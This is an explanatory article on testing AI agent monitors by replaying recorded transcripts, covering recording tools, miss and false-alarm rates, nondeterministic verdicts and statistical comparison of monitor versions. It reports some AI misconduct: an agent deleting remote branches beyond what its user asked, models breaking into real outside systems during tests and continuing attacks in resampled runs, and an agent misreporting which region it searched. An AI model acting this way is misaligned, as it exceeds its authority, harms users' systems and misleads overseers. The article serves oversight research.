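# Replaying recorded agent transcripts to test AI monitors

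## Agents, monitors and the idea of a replay test

A replay test checks an AI monitor against recordings of what AI agents did. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, until it stops. Each run leaves a transcript, the ordered record of the instructions, the messages, the model's reasoning where the developer can get it, the tool calls and the tool results. A monitor is any automated check that reads a transcript, or part of one, and scores or flags it. Some monitors are language models prompted with what to look for, and others only match patterns in the text.

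Developers often change a monitor by rewording its prompt, swapping its underlying model or moving its threshold. Any of these changes can make it miss harm that the old version caught. Waiting for agents to misbehave again is slow, and reckless if the behaviour is dangerous, so developers run the new version on old transcripts instead. This works only to the extent that a transcript matches what would happen live, which depends on what has changed.

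The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produces thousands of transcripts when it tests agents, and AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes each as equivalent to dozens of pages.

### A request to clean up branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small accident, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Developers keep some branches on their own machines (local) and share others through a server (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of their names, and issued a command to delete the matching branches from the server.

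A full transcript of such a run might have seven entries: the request, reasoning in which the agent decides that "old" means untouched for ninety days, the command to list the branches, the resulting list, a remark that the matching branches are stale and safe to remove, the delete command, and the server's confirmation.

A live monitor judges an action before it runs and can block it. Here it acts after the agent proposes the delete command but before the command affects the server. Anthropic's live classifier, part of its coding product, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it has three of the seven entries: the request, the list command and the delete command. Those three are enough to justify blocking the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

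Anthropic deliberately leaves out the rest because a remark that the branches are safe to remove could lead the classifier to approve the deletion, and tool results can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this material, however, the classifier cannot check whether a name in the delete command came from the server's list or whether the agent made it up.

An offline monitor reads the transcript after the branches are gone, so it can only report the deletion. But it can read all seven entries, including the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The reasoning may show whether the agent ever considered that the user meant local branches, and the confirmation shows how many remote branches the agent deleted. A sensible offline monitor would flag the run for a person to review. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*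 (2025), reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The chain of thought can also mislead a monitor, which may accept the claim that the branches are "stale and safe to remove".

Anthropic has used both offline and live monitoring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally checked its evaluations offline, with automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. After finding that its models had got into real outside systems during tests, it built a live classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

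A control protocol is the rule that turns a monitor's score or flag into a decision to allow the action, block it or ask a human. The rule can take the session's history into account. When Anthropic's coding product blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer way, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, it stops the agent and brings in the user. The agent in an old recording never received those blocks, which limits how much of a protocol a replay can test.

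### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that a monitor fails to flag. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In an example with fictional counts, a monitor scores 50 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions from 0 to 100 and flags every action that scores at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
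|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 | 3 | 90 | 910 | 6% | 9% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 25 | 975 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 80 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 995 | 20% | 0.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 catches three more harmful actions but raises 65 more false alarms. Raising it to 80 eliminates nearly all the false alarms but misses one harmful action in five. The scores are the same in every row. Because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

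Anthropic's classifier makes a similar trade with two checks in a row. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone past what the user authorised. Flagged actions then go to a slower check that reasons before it answers. With both checks, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second check could only lower false alarms and raise misses, because it can clear a flag but cannot add one. The sizes of these changes are less certain, because with only 52 overeager actions, a single case moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

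Neither rate reflects how rare harm is. If the fictional monitor, at a threshold of 50, checked a million actions of which 100 were harmful, it would catch 88 of the harmful ones and raise about 25,000 false alarms. People who have to review that many harmless cases stop looking closely. Anthropic built its classifier partly because users were approving 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and some had stopped paying attention to them.

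### Record and replay in ordinary software

In regression testing, programmers rerun a set of tests after every change to check that it hasn't broken something that used to work. Such a break is called a regression. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) recommend the same routine for agents after any change to the prompt, tools, knowledge base or model in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*.

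A regression test is useful only if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. This is hard to ensure for programs that rely on outside systems, because a test that fetches a web page will fail when the site is down. VCR, a library for the Ruby programming language, avoids this problem by saving the web request and the site's response to a file, the "cassette", on the first run. On later runs it answers the same request from the cassette without using the network. The *vcr* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, dates the code repository to February 2010. An earlier Ruby tool, NetRecorder, inspired VCR, and programmers have since ported the method to more than a dozen other languages.

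According to its documentation, VCR makes tests fast, deterministic and accurate. The tests stay fast and deterministic as long as the recording exists, but they may become inaccurate as sites change. VCR therefore has an option to record again at regular intervals.

Other tools record a whole program. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a recorder that began at Mozilla as a debugging aid. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, so a program that gets the same inputs at the same moments will do the same thing. rr logs whatever the program receives from the operating system, such as the contents of a file or the exact moment of an interruption. To replay the recording, it runs the program again and supplies the logged values, without opening any files the program had opened. On workloads that do little in parallel,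 rr slows the program by less than a factor of two.

The idea predates 2017, and O'Callahan and colleagues trace recorders for ordinary programs back to at least 1999. An early project called ReVirt recorded entire virtual machines, and VMware offered the same feature in a product before dropping it. Recording a program can change how it behaves. Because rr runs only one thread of a program at a time, some bugs that appear in normal use never appear under rr. Its developers had to add a mode that shuffles the scheduling to expose more of them.

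Complete logs also get large. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) argues for recording less. It deals with Servo, a browser engine whose tests failed intermittently, and records at the level of messages between threads and the order in which threads run. Recording at this higher level has less overhead, but the log misses anything that varies below it.

For agents, the natural boundary is the call to the model and the call to a tool. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) applies VCR's method to model calls. cagent saves each request to the model provider and its response in a file called a cassette, then replays the responses from that file in milliseconds and at no charge. Docker advises deleting the cassette and recording a new one when the agent's instructions change significantly.

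### Why running the agent again is no substitute

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments they passed to those tools were less consistent (0.69), and fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word. Arguments were least consistent for vague requests, with a similarity of 0.52 against 0.72 for clearly specified ones.

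Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict task failure, and calls that variation benign. It is not always benign for monitoring, because deleting a local branch and deleting a remote one can both be calls to the same command-line tool, with only the arguments distinguishing a cleanup from an accident. "Clean up old branches" is also the kind of vague request for which arguments varied most.

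Other studies have also found that agents act differently across runs of the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching and reading documents. Each model averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero helped some models more than others. In a smaller test at that setting, with five runs per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same path every time, while Llama 3.1 70B still averaged 2.3 different ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), with 60,000 runs, found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that the small early difference then grows into a different strategy.

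Yagubyan and Mehta tested models that are at least a generation behind the current ones. Newer models may be more consistent, but they also take on longer tasks, and in Mehta's data the questions that took more steps produced more distinct paths.

Outside the laboratory, tools add further variation between runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points out that tools read external state that has since changed, and that retries alter how many times a step runs. The branch accident is an extreme case because the agent's own action changed the state. Only the recording preserves the original situation. If the agent ran again on that repository, the list command would no longer return the deleted branches, so the same delete command would have nothing to match.

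### Three uses of a recording

*Rescoring* runs a monitor over a fixed transcript without regenerating any of it, so only the monitor varies. This shows whether a new version of the monitor would flag what the old version flagged in the same run.

*Regeneration*, which many authors call resampling, continues a prefix (a transcript cut off at a chosen point) by sampling new agent output. The history up to the cut stays fixed, so the samples show what a model would do next in that situation.

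*Cut-point replay* runs chosen steps live and takes the rest from the recording, as in the tests that Chawla and Koul build from past failures. The recorded steps stay fixed, so a tester can see how changing one component, such as adding a check before the delete command, affects the run.

Replay is routinely used for rescoring. AISI worked with the company Meridian Labs on a tool for this, *Inspect Scout*, which runs monitors (called "scanners") over thousands of stored transcripts. Users can check the scanners' accuracy against examples that people have labelled.

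Anthropic used both rescoring and regeneration in a September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which its models had got into outside systems. It ran newer live and offline monitors on the incidents to see which would have caught the behaviour. It also restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts. One model had broken off its attack in the original run after concluding that its target was real, but in most of the restarted runs it kept attacking. Rescoring the original transcript alone would not have revealed this, because a transcript records only one of the many outcomes that the same situation could have produced.

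The right way to use a replay depends on what the team has changed. If the team rewords an offline monitor's prompt, rescoring the branch transcript closely approximates a real run, because the agent never saw that prompt and would have acted the same way. A live monitor is harder to test, because a new block would have made the agent look for another route, so the recording is valid only up to that block. If the team replaces the agent's model, it needs regeneration to test whether the new model would also write the recorded delete command, because rescoring only covers what the old model wrote.

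## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

Each kind of replay needs something different from the recording. To rescore a run, a developer needs the text that the monitor read. To regenerate a step, the developer needs everything the model received at that point, including its settings. For cut-point replay, the developer needs the output of every step that will not run again. An ordinary log may not hold enough for any of these, because developers usually keep logs to trace faults and score results.

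### Capturing each step

Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, records an agent at its *boundaries*, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which step to run next (a routing decision). A second run can diverge from the first at any of these points. The developer marks each boundary with one line of code, and Chronicle saves the input, the output, the model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, every time the agent crosses it. AI Engineer's *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Chawla and Koul, recommends also saving the build number of the agent's code and any documents the agent retrieved. It adds that recording network traffic is not enough, because some tools run inside the agent's own process without using the network.

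An agent that works in a loop crosses the same boundary many times, so Chronicle numbers the crossings. In the branch accident, model call 1 produced the list command and tool call 1 ran it. Model call 2 then produced the delete command and tool call 2 ran it. During a replay, the second model call receives the answer recorded for model call 2.

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes a system that finds recorded answers by content rather than by number. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, and returns a recorded answer only if the hash matches. If a developer rewords the agent's instructions, lookup by number still returns the answer the model wrote under the old ones. Lookup by hash finds no match, so by default Nakajima's system calls the model again. *Repair or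 Resample?* (2026), on debugging groups of agents, requires both the number and the content to match before a replay may use a recorded result.

The settings a developer requests can differ from those used in the run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the requested sampling settings and those sent to the provider. It adds that a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, does not guarantee that a remote service will return the same output when a request is repeated.

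The recorder should also not depend on the agent's own account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) mentions an agent that reported searching the Montreal cloud region when its tool call specified Ashburn. The paper proposes intercepting tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately, and writing them to logs that the agent can read but not modify. A monitor that looks for false reports can only be tested on a recording that contains the real call.

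### What to save about the monitor

A record of the agent's steps does not show how the monitor judged them. Here is an invented record for the delete command, using the 0-to-100 scale and the threshold of 50 from the earlier example.

| Field | Example | Use in a replay test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The request, the list command and the delete command, formatted as the monitor received them | Reproduces the old verdict |
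| Version | Prompt 14, with the name and settings of the underlying model | Links a changed verdict to a changed monitor |
| Score | 62 | Lets the team try other thresholds |
| Threshold | 50 | Separates a changed score from a moved threshold |
| Outcome | Blocked; agent told to find a safer way | Marks where the live monitor began to affect the run |

The exact input matters because a monitor rarely reads the raw transcript. Anthropic's live classifier gets three of the seven entries in the branch example, so code must remove the other four. If a team saves only the full transcript and later changes that code, it can't tell whether a change in the verdict comes from the monitor or from the code that prepares its input. The team still needs the full transcript in case the next version of the monitor reads more.

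The recorded outcome shows why a transcript ends where it does. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts ends the task when it flags an action. Without a record of that, the run looks the same as one in which the agent gave up.

*Faramesh* (2026) sets a similar standard for systems that authorise agents' actions. A decision record is complete if someone can evaluate the decision again from the record alone, without the agent's reasoning or any live system. A developer can then test a new policy on old actions. The standard suits fixed rules, which always give the same answer to the same input. It is too weak for a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because a complete record can leave the agent's reasoning out. A monitor that is itself a language model may also score the same input differently each time. Its stored score is only one sample, so the team should run the old version on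 the same input several times before attributing a difference in scores to the new version.

### Chronicle's tests and what they caught

Besides cut-point replay, Chronicle offers *full replay*, in which every boundary returns its recorded output. No model or marked tool runs, so full replay tests only the ordinary code between the boundaries.

Chawla and Koul tried cut-point replay on six incidents: a refund that used the order number as the amount, an invoice in the wrong currency, an oversized share sale, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. Each agent makes a model call, a tool call and another model call. In the share sale, a user asks to sell about $1,000 of stock. The model enters 1,000 as the number of shares, so the tool sells $190,000 worth at $190 a share.

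The fix is a guard in the tool that refuses such an order. To test it, Chronicle replays the model's recorded mistake, runs the guarded tool live on it, and checks that the tool blocks the sale. Asking the model again would be a worse test because it might get the number right, leaving the guard nothing to block. On all six incidents, the unguarded tool failed the test, while the guarded tool and a harmless rewording of it both passed.

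For comparison, Chawla and Koul also ran tests that *stub* every boundary, returning the recorded output instead of running the step. These tests failed the unguarded tool, the fixed tool and the harmless rewording. The tool's code never ran, so adding a guard to it could not change the recorded $190,000 sale that the test checked.

Chawla and Koul measured how much this matters by making 192 *mutants* of the guarded tools, each with one small change to the code, such as a different comparison sign. A test catches a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the correct version. Cut-point tests caught 51 mutants, and tests that stubbed everything caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 31 changed only details that the test deliberately ignored, such as a status label. The other 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings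 could have caught them. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through.

Both results carry over to monitors. A replay that reuses the old monitor's recorded verdict will pass however bad the new monitor is, so the monitor has to run live. A single transcript also covers only one input. If a monitor scores a recorded action at 90, replaying that action will not reveal a threshold change from 50 to 80, even though the monitor now misses actions that score between the two.

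Recording takes little time or storage. Chronicle adds a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call, and stores at most 1.44 KB. When Chawla and Koul timed calls to a small real model with recording on and off, the difference was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between calls.

The evidence for Chronicle is otherwise thin. All six agents use a simulated model that always gives the same answer, so 20 identical replays confirm that the lookup works but do not test recording with a real provider. The agents have three steps, with no loops or retries, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. Chronicle also checks only how often a run crosses each boundary, not in what order. If listing and deleting were separate tools, an agent that deleted the branches before listing them would pass. Chawla and Koul say an order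 check would be easy to add, but the version they tested lacks one. If a developer forgets to mark a boundary, that step runs live during the replay without warning.

A replay that runs a step live by accident can repeat a real action. Kitaru, a replay tool from the software company ZenML, sends tool calls to the real tools by default, and ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* warns that replaying a refund will refund the card again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports a related problem with a system of the same name, which keeps verifiable records of agent runs. The system replayed ten runs using recorded model answers and no live model calls, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight hung while trying to reach outside machines, because NovaFabric did not serve recorded tool results.

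ZenML recommends replaying a run unchanged before changing anything. If the unchanged replay does not match the original, the run depends on something outside the recording, and a replay with a change in it cannot reliably show what the change did. A monitor test can begin the same way, by rescoring the transcript with the old version of the monitor and comparing the new score with the stored one.

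### Mock replay

Chronicle's tests keep the model's answers fixed and run the tool. Mock replay, which Vispute and Kadam proposed in March 2026, instead runs a new model or prompt on an old task and supplies the recorded tool results. The software then compares the two runs' conclusions at each step and their final verdicts. In Vispute and Kadam's example, a newer model investigates an old database failure without accessing the database.

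Vispute and Kadam present this as a design. They planned to test it on 50 past incidents with a changed prompt, but they report no results. ZenML's tool can also run a new model with recorded tool results, but its guide gives no measurements either.

The design works only while the new model makes tool calls that the old one also made. If it first lists the local branches, which the original agent never did, the recording contains no result to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore requires an explicit rule for unmatched calls. ZenML's tool can stop the replay, return an error to the agent or supply a result written in advance. Other systems use a tool simulator, a model that makes up a plausible result.

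### What recordings lose

A recorder can save only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, and some systems save none. NovaFabric omits the model's internal reasoning by design. Vispute and Kadam ask the agent to write down its intent and conclusions at each step, but they acknowledge that the agent may invent a tidy explanation afterwards. Such notes cannot replace the chain of thought when testing a monitor that reads it, and the monitor's verdict may change without it.

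A step that reads a clock or queries a database can give a different result when it is replayed with the same input. A Chronicle record is faithful only if each step's output is determined by its recorded input. *Proof of Execution* (2026) separates steps that always give the same result, steps that a developer can replay against a saved copy of the data, and steps that no replay can reproduce because nobody captured their outside inputs. Nakajima's system has a strict mode that finds unrecorded inputs by running the code again and stopping at the first event that differs from the log. Monitors can have unrecorded inputs too. If a monitor's prompt contains the current date or a list of approved users, the recording needs to include their values from the day of the run.

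Some agents send several tool calls at once, which Chronicle cannot yet capture. *Repair or Resample?* says a recording must include the order of events. Timestamps do not always show that order because, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes, the clocks of different machines are not reliable enough. The order matters most for a live monitor, whose verdict may depend on which results had arrived when it judged the action.

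Models often stream their output a few words at a time. Chronicle saves only the assembled text, which is enough to test an offline monitor but not to determine how early a live monitor would have interrupted an answer.

On long tasks, an agent may replace its older messages with a summary to save space. From then on, the full transcript contains text the model can no longer see. If the recorder keeps only the shortened version, it loses text the model saw earlier. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, records an explicit marker when the model's context is reset, rather than inferring the reset from a change in the messages. Saving the complete input of every model call is safer but takes more space. Vispute and Kadam estimate that cumulative snapshots of a ten-step run take about 560 KB, compared with 25 to 130 KB for their own format.

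Recorders can also fail without anyone noticing. An early version of NovaFabric saved no network calls, file events or human approvals from any real run, and reported no error. A team testing a monitor with those recordings could not have learned which actions a person had approved. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the gap by comparing each recording with a list of the kinds of event it should contain. After repairs, NovaFabric captured all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. On average, it still captured only 65% of the kinds of event on the lists, mostly because it cannot yet record the others, such as commands run in a separate process.

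### Trace formats

The closest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. It records each operation in a run as a *span*, with a start time, an end time and named fields, and groups related spans into a *trace*. Kohl and colleagues use one trace for each user message and the agent's response to it, and link the traces of a conversation with a shared identifier.

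OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the temperature, the seed, the model requested and the model that answered. Saving the instructions, the messages and the model's output is optional, and software may let users shorten the messages. The conventions advise against saving tool definitions by default because they can be long. A trace can therefore follow the standard and still contain no text for a monitor to read, so a team that wants to replay its traces has to turn on text recording before the run.

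The format is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI. Version 1.37 reorganised the chat history and renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry told existing tools to keep producing the older format unless a user chooses the new one, so two tools can record the same run differently. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21 they were still marked as in development, and the new repository had no official release. Transcripts collected over a year may therefore be in several formats. NovaFabric puts a version number in every record, so a developer can at least tell which version an old record uses before converting it.

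### Secrets, personal data and retention

A recording copies whatever the agent read, including things nobody meant to share. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed running programs and printed a secret access key along with them. Chronicle removes secrets before it writes anything to disk. This is safer than cleaning the files later, but if Chronicle removes something the monitor needed, it can't be recovered in a replay.

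Xia and Park treat branch names as private. If the software replaced every name in the branch example with the word BRANCH, a monitor could no longer check whether the branches the agent deleted were on the server's list. The monitor could still check this if each branch had its own numbered placeholder throughout. But the placeholders would still hide that a branch was called "production", which might be the best reason to block the command.

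Xia and Park found that four models acting as agents completed 2.5% of 200 tasks when generic labels replaced private values, compared with 93.5% to 100% on the original text. SlotGuard preserves the format of the values it hides, so a file path still looks like a path and a fake key looks like a real one. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. Redaction may affect monitors less, because they only read these values, while agents have to use them in commands.

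*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) studied a different task, working out which agent in a group wrote which text, and found that replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders barely changed accuracy in most of nine settings. Identifying the author may not depend much on such details, but a monitor needs them to check whether a payment went to the right account.

Redaction software also removes things that are not secret. NovaFabric's rules caught all 14 types of planted credentials, but in every run they also removed a commit hash (which identifies a version of some code), a file fingerprint and a run identifier, because these look like access keys. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili tightened the rules, the software kept all three and still caught all 14 types. However, it no longer recognises one company's older keys, which have the same form as a run identifier.

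Before discarding the original text, a team can check for such losses by running the current monitor on both the original and the redacted version. If the scores differ, the redaction has removed something the monitor uses. The problem does not arise if the live monitor already receives redacted text and the recording keeps exactly that text.

Discarding whole runs is riskier for a test set than for training data. *TrajLong* (2026), which prepares agent transcripts for training models, drops every run labelled unsafe and every run that prominently identifies a company. That is reasonable for training, but a test set built by the same rule would lose the harmful runs needed to measure a monitor's miss rate.

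Time limits can have the same effect. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software deletes records after 14 days, or once there are more than 50, unless someone marks a record to keep. It could delete a rare harmful run before the next version of the monitor is ready. Keeping every record is also risky, because redaction misses some secrets and a longer-lived archive exposes them for longer. For monitor tests, a team could keep the harmful runs and a random sample of harmless ones to measure false alarms, and let the rest expire.

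## Comparing two versions of a monitor on the same transcripts

Rescoring gives the clearest results when a team changes only the monitor, but chance can still account for a difference between the two versions. A monitor built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same transcript from one run to the next, and the other version might have done better on a different set of transcripts.

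### The procedure

1. Freeze the test set: the transcripts, the exact text that each version of the monitor will receive, and a label of harmful or harmless for each transcript. Write down the release rule at the same time.
2. Run the old and new versions several times each on every transcript, with the settings they have in real use.
3. For each transcript, record how often each version flagged it. Count unreadable outputs separately.
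4. Compare the versions case by case. Among the harmful transcripts, count the catches that the new version lost and those it gained. Do the same for false alarms on the harmless ones.
5. Read every transcript whose verdict changed, in either direction.
6. Apply the release rule.

According to ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production*, the company's replay tool, Kitaru, prevents changes to a saved set of recorded runs and creates a new version of the set when a run is added. Kitaru can also reuse the old monitor version's stored results instead of running it again. This is risky for a monitor on a hosted model, because the provider may have changed its servers since those results were produced. Alternating the two monitor versions on the same day exposes both to the same conditions.

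Unreadable outputs can be common. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot test of language models as judges in which about 24% of one model's answers had no extractable verdict because they hit their length limit first. Requiring a fixed output format brought the figure close to zero. If the code around a monitor treats a missing verdict as "harmless", any harmful transcript without a verdict is missed, so the test should handle missing verdicts as the live system does.

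Reading the changed cases can reveal wrong labels as well as faults in the monitor. The gains need as much scrutiny as the losses, because correcting only the labels that count against the new version biases the result in its favour. Reading also shows what kind of mistake the monitor makes. Anthropic found that in most of its live classifier's misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this, but no rewording it tried did more good than harm.

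### Why the same transcript can get two verdicts

An ordinary regression test expects the same input to give the same output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that systems built on language models break this assumption. Chawla and Koul avoid the problem by having Chronicle's tests check what the agent did. Chronicle can also use a language model to judge looser properties such as safety, but Chawla and Koul treat its verdict as advisory.

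If a monitor explains its verdict, a test that requires identical text will fail because the wording varies. Requiring identical scores is little better, because a change from 62 to 60 fails the test even though both scores are above a threshold of 50. Comparing only the final verdicts removes most of these false failures, but the verdicts vary too.

Developers often set the temperature to zero to prevent this. The model then always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which should make its output repeatable. Regression suites and model-based judges commonly rely on this repeatability, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), but the output can still vary. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it sent an open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero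 and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so a request's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. This changes the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist Richard Feynman's 1918 birth date. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

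Besides batching, a server also changes the arithmetic when it reuses its stored work on text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary. Such reuse is likely in a replay test, which sends the same long transcripts again and again.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on the probabilities models assign to tokens was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and large for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A monitor that answers "yes" or "no" should therefore give the same answer each time on transcripts where it strongly favors one answer, but sometimes change its answer on borderline ones.

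Developers can remove this variation if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch required repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

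A test could tolerate that drawback, but repeatable output may be misleading. If the live monitor runs on an ordinary server, its verdicts on borderline actions will still vary between runs, and a test that always gives the same verdict will hide this.

### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari measured how often a model's verdict changes when it judges the same input again. Four models judged which of two chat answers was better, ten times per pair, at temperature zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average, and its verdict changed at least once across the ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons. Runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13%, while runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% on a second benchmark.

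Other studies found variation of a similar size. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when asked again or when a random string was added to the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models at their default temperature on comparisons chosen to be close. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for the same question. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

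*The Instability of Safety* (2025) is closer to monitoring, because its judge labelled responses to harmful requests. For some prompts, a model had produced five identical responses, so the judge should have given all five the same label. It gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts when the responses came from a Llama model, and for 9 of 154 when they came from Qwen 2.5. The same judge can therefore be less consistent on one agent's output than on another's.

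Most of these judges compared the quality of chat answers, and newer models may be more consistent. But the judges differed so much in consistency that a team has to measure how much its own monitor varies between runs. If it varied as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Arena-Hard, two runs of the same version on 200 transcripts would give different verdicts on about ten. A test that required every verdict to match would then fail almost every time, even though the monitor hadn't changed. At Haiku's rate, it would still fail about one time in four.

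### Flaky cases and regressions

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that flaky tests account for 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects. A monitor regresses on a transcript when the new version is less likely to flag it than the old one. Telling a regression from flakiness takes repeated runs, as in these invented results for three harmful transcripts.

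| Transcript | Old version flags | New version flags | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | Regression |
| B | 6 of 10 runs | 5 of 10 runs | Flaky under both versions |
| C | 10 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs | Probably weaker; needs more runs |

If each version were run only once, transcript B would look like a lost catch about 30% of the time and like a gain 20% of the time. Transcript C is harder to interpret because a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if both versions were equally likely to flag it, and there are many chances for this to happen in a set of 200 transcripts.

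Every transcript, or at least every one whose result changed between versions, should get the same number of runs. If the team reruns only the catches that the new version lost, and stops counting those that reappear as losses, the test is biased towards releasing the new version. Some of the gains are also luck and would disappear on a rerun.

Before comparing versions, a team can compare the old version with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The differences should average zero, and their spread shows how much of a later difference could be noise. Kaplan also trains models on known amounts of harmful advice to check that the method detects the resulting damage. A team could similarly delete one rule from a monitor's prompt and see whether the comparison detects the change.

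The number of runs needed depends on their purpose. Ayyagari recommends at least five. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority vote to match the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time. For a monitor that judges each action only once, however, the share of runs that flagged a transcript is a better summary than the majority vote. If the monitor flags a harmful transcript in three runs out of five, the transcript counts as caught under a majority vote, but the live monitor would miss that action about 40% of the time.

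Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much repeated runs can help. For *n* transcripts with *K* runs each, the variance of the average result is

(variation between transcripts + average variation between runs ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Collecting more transcripts shrinks both terms, while running the monitor more times on each transcript shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Most monitors give consistent results on most transcripts, so extra runs would help them less.

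If a monitor answers in one token without reasoning first, like the fast filter in Anthropic's classifier, and the provider returns token probabilities, the team can record the probability of "yes" directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. That changes the system under test, and it can make a case the monitor flags 60% of the time look like one it always flags.

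### Testing the difference

Suppose we run the old and new versions of a monitor once each on a test set that contains 200 harmful transcripts. The old version catches 170 of them and the new one catches 164, so the miss rate rises from 15% to 18%.

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 156 | 14 |
| Old version misses | 8 | 22 |

The versions agree on 178 transcripts, which therefore say nothing about which one is better. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results, the exact McNemar test, uses only the other 22. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. *EvoUndo* (2026) gives the formula for *b* losses and *c* gains:

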